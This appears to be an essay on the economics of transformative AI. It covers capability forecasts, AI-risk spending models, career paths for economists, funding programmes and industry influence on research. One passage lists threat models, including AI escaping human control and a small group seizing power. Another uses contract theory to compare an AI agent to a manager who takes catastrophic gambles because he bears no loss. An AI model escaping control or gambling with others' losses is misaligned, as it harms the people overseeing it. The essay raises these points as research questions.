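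The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published some of the earliest projected dates for AI capabilities. In its scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027, then speeds up AI research enough to reach superintelligence within months. Several of its authors thought later dates more likely, so the scenario is better read as an early possibility than as the group's central forecast.

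These dates are relevant to Webb's dispute with Davidson, even though they aren't forecasts of when AI will change employment or GDP, because the bottlenecks Webb describes are weakest inside AI companies. A laboratory can use AI for AI research without getting permission from a medical association or persuading cautious customers. A take-off, in which such research quickly leads to much stronger AI, could therefore begin while hospitals and banks are still testing earlier models.

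### What the models offer governments

Economic models can still help when forecasts are this uncertain, because they show what a policy would cost and which facts the answer depends on. Webb's discussion of competition is an example. A company with no rivals charges more, so fewer people buy its product and the technology spreads more slowly. He says that three suppliers are only slightly better than one, and that prices come close to costs only when there are about ten. In 2023 he was spending about $5 a day on language models, which he could afford but many students could not.

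A safety rule that restricts only models much larger than today's leaves newcomers free to compete at the existing scale, but one that also stops them from building ordinary models protects the incumbents and raises prices. If governments choose the stricter rule, Webb suggests regulating AI companies like water suppliers, with a cap on their prices. The cap could halve each year, and companies that cut costs faster would keep the extra profit. Carollo and colleagues report that a handful of companies still dominate AI development in the United States, though freely available models, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly. The price model doesn't measure how much danger the stricter rule removes, so it can't show whether the rule is worth having.

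Charles Jones, Webb's co-author on the ideas paper, tried to put a number on the danger. According to a column in DT Next, he first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth

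0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spreading that sum over 20 years gives about 5 per cent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during COVID to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

Spending the 5 per cent would be worthwhile only if it removed the whole risk. If it cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the benefit would be $10,000 per person, enough to justify spending about half a per cent of GDP a year. Jones therefore builds a fuller model that varies the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending. In most of the cases he considers, the model justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, even if it gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

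The result is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on caring about the distant future or believing that disaster is likely. Its weak point is that, although economists have long experience of valuing a reduction in the risk of death, nobody has comparable data on how much safety a billion dollars of AI research buys.

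## Whether economists should do this work, and how they enter it

Some economists want their colleagues to fill the many gaps in this research, including the missing data on what safety spending achieves. They argue that it is worth making a career of this work because the stakes are high, too few people do it, and measuring AI's effect on jobs, as Webb does, is a good use of an economist's time. They also argue that the available jobs let people publish their findings and that AI will leave economists something to do.

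### High stakes and few researchers

Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. His colleague Joel Becker repeats Cunningham's argument in an undated essay, *Economists, mobilize*. Cunningham argues that AI has a better than 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, which would be an unprecedented shock to society. He concludes that economists should treat this prospect as urgently as they would the Second World War or COVID.

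The argument works even for someone who thinks AI this strong is unlikely, and the average economist seems to accept something close to its first step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. This scenario is about as drastic as the event Cunningham describes, though not quite the same, and would come sooner.

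The economists disagree with Cunningham about the second step. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects annual growth of 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent in the general forecast. The United States last grew that fast over a ten-year period from 1992 to 2001, which was not an upheaval on the scale of a world war. In the same scenario, the share of adults who have a job or want one would fall from 62.6 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall. In explaining their forecasts, economists mentioned slow diffusion, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population, so this is largely the dispute between Webb and Davidson about bottlenecks again. An extra percentage point of growth is believable for 2030, when firms would have had little time to buy the robots, but less so for 2050. The economists are unsure themselves, and their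 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 per cent.

Becker says the field is neglected, because groups like METR have too few people to answer some of the most basic questions, and that so little work has been done that a newcomer can contribute quickly. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges". Three are familiar to economists, namely growth, innovation and the distribution of income. The other six are who holds decision-making power, economic relations between countries, how information spreads, AI safety, people's well-being, and the transition itself.

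But the field is getting less neglected. In July 2026 those three economists and Cunningham organised a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 researchers signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and within days the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Signing takes little effort, so the total doesn't show how many have changed what they study. Funding is better evidence that the field is less neglected. Anthropic has committed $200 million to outside research, according to its *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), and OpenAI's foundation plans to spend $250 million on research into AI's economic effects, according to Brent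 Orrell's newsletter *The Daily Scrape*. All five of Anthropic's priorities concern workers, incomes or public spending. If that is typical, labour questions will become crowded first, and an economist who wants a neglected topic would do better with another challenge, such as safety risks.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected, in a post quoted by Axios, that the statement's signatories were telling policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates who signed, replied that AI companies are now aiming at machines that displace people, so steering has to come first. Cochrane's complaint is a good argument against hasty regulation but a weak one against research, which is meant to reduce policymakers' ignorance.

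Some people who expect AI to be very powerful also argue against building the field. Most economists expected slower progress than AI has made, and a new academic field takes years to build, so this one could mature too late. It might also matter only in the narrow range of futures where AI transforms the economy without killing everyone or making everything abundant. On this view, projects that combine economics with political science, history and computer science would be a better investment.

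Economists do have a poor record, but the DeepMind researchers Webb asked about the Foucault essay were also wrong by about two decades, in the same direction. Economists' views of the technology have since caught up with those of AI experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and AI experts gave 62 per cent. The objection about lateness is stronger, but it applies mostly to new departments and journals, because an economist who joins an existing team can start straight away. As for the narrow range of futures, some economists are trying to change which future happens by studying races between AI companies or liability for accidents.

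### Whether jobs are the right thing to study

Becker wants these recruits to work out how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how quickly something like superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do given the answers. He would not send them to study the labour market, and he calls applied studies of older AI "very much not first-order". Webb's scores fit that description because they rest on patents from before language models took off. Jobs and diffusion matter to Becker mainly because they affect how much productive capacity the leading AI companies will soon control.

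*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide on an effective altruism forum, starts from catastrophic risks instead. It tells economists to first decide what they value, including how much weight to give future generations, and then choose a risk to work on. Its examples are AI that escapes human control, a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, a small group seizing lasting power, and people using AI to do great harm.

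Existing economic theory suits some of these problems well. Contract theory is about how one party can get another to act in its interest without seeing everything the other does. The guide cites Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that if an employer doesn't know all the actions open to a worker, the contract with the best guaranteed outcome for the employer pays the worker a fixed share of output.

Suppose a farm manager gets 10 per cent of the output and knows a method that yields £100,000 but takes effort he values at £2,000. That leaves him £8,000 better off. He will switch to a method the owner has never heard of only if it leaves him at least as well off, so even if it takes no effort, it must yield at least £80,000. The owner therefore keeps at least £72,000, whichever method the manager chooses.

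That guarantee assumes that no action can do severe damage. Suppose the manager finds an easy method that yields £200,000 nine times in ten and otherwise ruins the land, which costs the owner £10 million. The manager can't pay a tenth of that loss, so his expected pay is £18,000 and he takes the gamble. The owner loses £838,000 on average. An AI agent is in a similar position, because it has no money to lose. The open question, which the guide takes from the UK AI Security Institute, is what arrangement works best when making the agent safer also makes it less useful. According to the guide, questions about outright catastrophe are probably hard to publish in economics, because economists like trade-offs, and this probably leaves those questions more neglected.

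The case for labour data is still good, and part of it follows from Becker's own question about policy. A government can't choose a response without knowing who is losing work and for how long. Anthropic points out in its research agenda that American support for displaced workers assumes joblessness is temporary. If people who lose work to AI find new jobs within a year, longer unemployment benefits might be enough. If they don't, they will need some other source of income. A labour ministry can't learn which case it is dealing with from a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

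Lawmakers are also reluctant to act until they have more data, according to Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation focused on AI and workers, in Tiku (2026), *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a Washington Post article. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, argues that AI could create pockets of disruption that aggregate figures hide, so national totals may not give lawmakers enough warning. Some of the data has to be collected now, because nobody in 2030 can go back and survey workers about what they did all day in 2026.

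Becker's list of projects is also closer to labour economics than his remark suggests. He wants randomised trials of AI use in technical work and repeated surveys of technical workers' productivity. Both are standard methods in labour economics, applied to the people whose output determines how fast AI improves.

Economists at an OpenAI event argued that records of how people use its products give a more grounded picture than exposure scores alone. But Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research team, told Tiku that usage data won't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. Researchers would also need the employer's records, which AI companies don't have.

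### Where economists can do the work

AI companies have been hiring prominent academics. Tiku reports that Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Charles Jones of Stanford, whose estimate of the value of AI safety appeared earlier. All three are on leave from their universities. The companies offer better pay, unusual data, large amounts of computing power and perhaps some influence over the product. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that his team wants to test whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them. He said he didn't know whether it was possible.

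Evaluation groups ask for a more technical mix of skills. Tom Cunningham's staff page at METR lists work on AI benchmarks, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and models of AI improving itself. Before joining METR, he earned a doctorate from the London School of Economics, was an assistant professor in Stockholm, and worked at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI.

People who don't want to work for or alongside AI developers can work at universities or public institutions instead. Central banks now do some of this research. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago co-wrote the forecasting survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which the bank published as a working paper. In government, Britain's AI Economics Institute is one possible employer, and the White House Council of Economic Advisers is a more established route. The Council borrows many of its senior economists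 from universities and takes junior staff who are in doctoral programmes or about to start one.

Grants and fellowships matter more for people earlier in their careers. The details below come from Anthropic, its fellowship listing (2026), OpenAI (2026) and the University of Chicago. The fellowship's entry requirements come from the job board WFH.team.

| Programme | What it offers | Who it is for | Status |
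|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research fund | Mostly $5–30 million a project, never under $1 million | Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits | Called for proposals in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's small grants | $10,000–50,000 for work of up to six months | Economists, data scientists and doctoral students | Closed |
| Anthropic's economics and policy fellowship | $3,850 a week for four months | Graduates with the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | July 2026 intake closed in May |
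| OpenAI's research exchange | Joint research projects | Outside researchers | First group named by August 2026 |
| Chicago's AI fellowship | Up to $25,000, plus living costs | Visiting scholars | Ran in spring 2026 |

This mix is bad for a doctoral student with a good idea and no institution behind it. Anthropic says it found it hard to manage many small grants at once, and its large fund doesn't accept individuals. The fellowships are more promising, since companies tend to take new fellows repeatedly. Anthropic says its wider fellows programme is open to people regardless of previous experience and aims to produce a public piece of work, such as a paper.

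The effective altruism guide suggests that newcomers, before choosing a project, ask people in policy what research they need. It also suggests writing to an organisation's junior members, who are the most likely to answer.

### Company money and honest research

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing people who spoke to WIRED, says limits on what he could publish had frustrated him. In a farewell message he reportedly described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left. This account is second-hand, but Brad Carson described similar restrictions to Tiku. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers wouldn't let them publish, though he declined to name the firms. Carson chairs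 a political fundraising group that Anthropic backs, so he isn't an obvious enemy of the industry.

A company can mislead the public by choosing which studies to publish, even if every economist on its staff is honest. For example, its economists might complete ten sound studies, five of which find that AI harms workers. If the company withholds three of those five, readers see seven studies, five of them reassuring. Every published number is correct, but outsiders can't tell what is missing.

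The companies answer that the world needs more evidence and that they are well placed to supply it. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, says its research produces better data even when the findings are bad news for AI. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, says publishing quickly helps policymakers act while they still can. A Google spokesperson also said society needs more research and data. Kinder gives Anthropic credit for openly sharing data on how people use Claude. These are reasonable points, but they leave open who decides whether an awkward paper is published, so an economist with a job offer should ask and get the answer in writing.

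Researchers who stay at universities still face this problem. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Tiku that the prospect of a job in the industry can narrow what academics choose to study. The companies' grants and data could also narrow the research of people who never join them. Casper has promised never to work for a big tech company, which protects his independence but could reduce his influence. A friend of his in Congress claims that lawmakers prefer experts with an industry connection.

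### When AI can do the analysis

Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI can already do much of an economist's job. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. He has built a system that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours.

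Furman applies the task model to his own career. As a junior staffer in the 1990s he tracked data, wrote memos and drafted reports, and he thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that work under the direction of senior economists. As chair he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings, which AI can't do. But he thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the policy process, are safer than some senior economists at his old office, because so much of the junior staff's work is running meetings and building coalitions.

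*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects replies from several economists who disagreed with an earlier version of the claim. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said the work depends on reading the room and knowing how a number fits the president's agenda. That is true, but Furman keeps ten people on partly for that kind of judgment. Casey Mulligan's reply challenges the claim more strongly. He built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists, because faster and better research increased the demand for it.

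Mulligan is describing the productivity effect. If ten people can do the work of 35, the council would keep all 35 only if it wanted about 3.5 times as much analysis. An agency with a long backlog might want that much, but the council probably wouldn't, because a president can't read 3.5 times as many memos.

Furman's junior staff went on to run parts of the Treasury and to found research centres. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where such people will come from if nobody hires beginners. Each office saves money by cutting junior posts, but experienced economists will be harder to find fifteen years later, whoever needs them, so no single office has much reason to fix the problem. Anthropic's fund is looking for experiments on it, including apprenticeships that could build expertise once AI has taken over the junior tasks.

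Timing makes the choice harder for students. Webb began his doctorate in 2014 and released his exposure paper in 2019. At the same pace, someone who starts in 2027 will have a paper in 2032, but Becker thinks a dramatic acceleration in AI may begin within the next few years. If it does, the case for this career is much stronger for people who already have the training than for those who would need five years to get it.

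In 2023 Webb advised economists to pair knowledge of AI with a specialism. Furman's account suggests choosing one that involves more than analysis at a desk. For example, an economist who knows how a state unemployment office works can persuade its managers to run a trial of a new benefit, and can leave much of the data analysis to AI.
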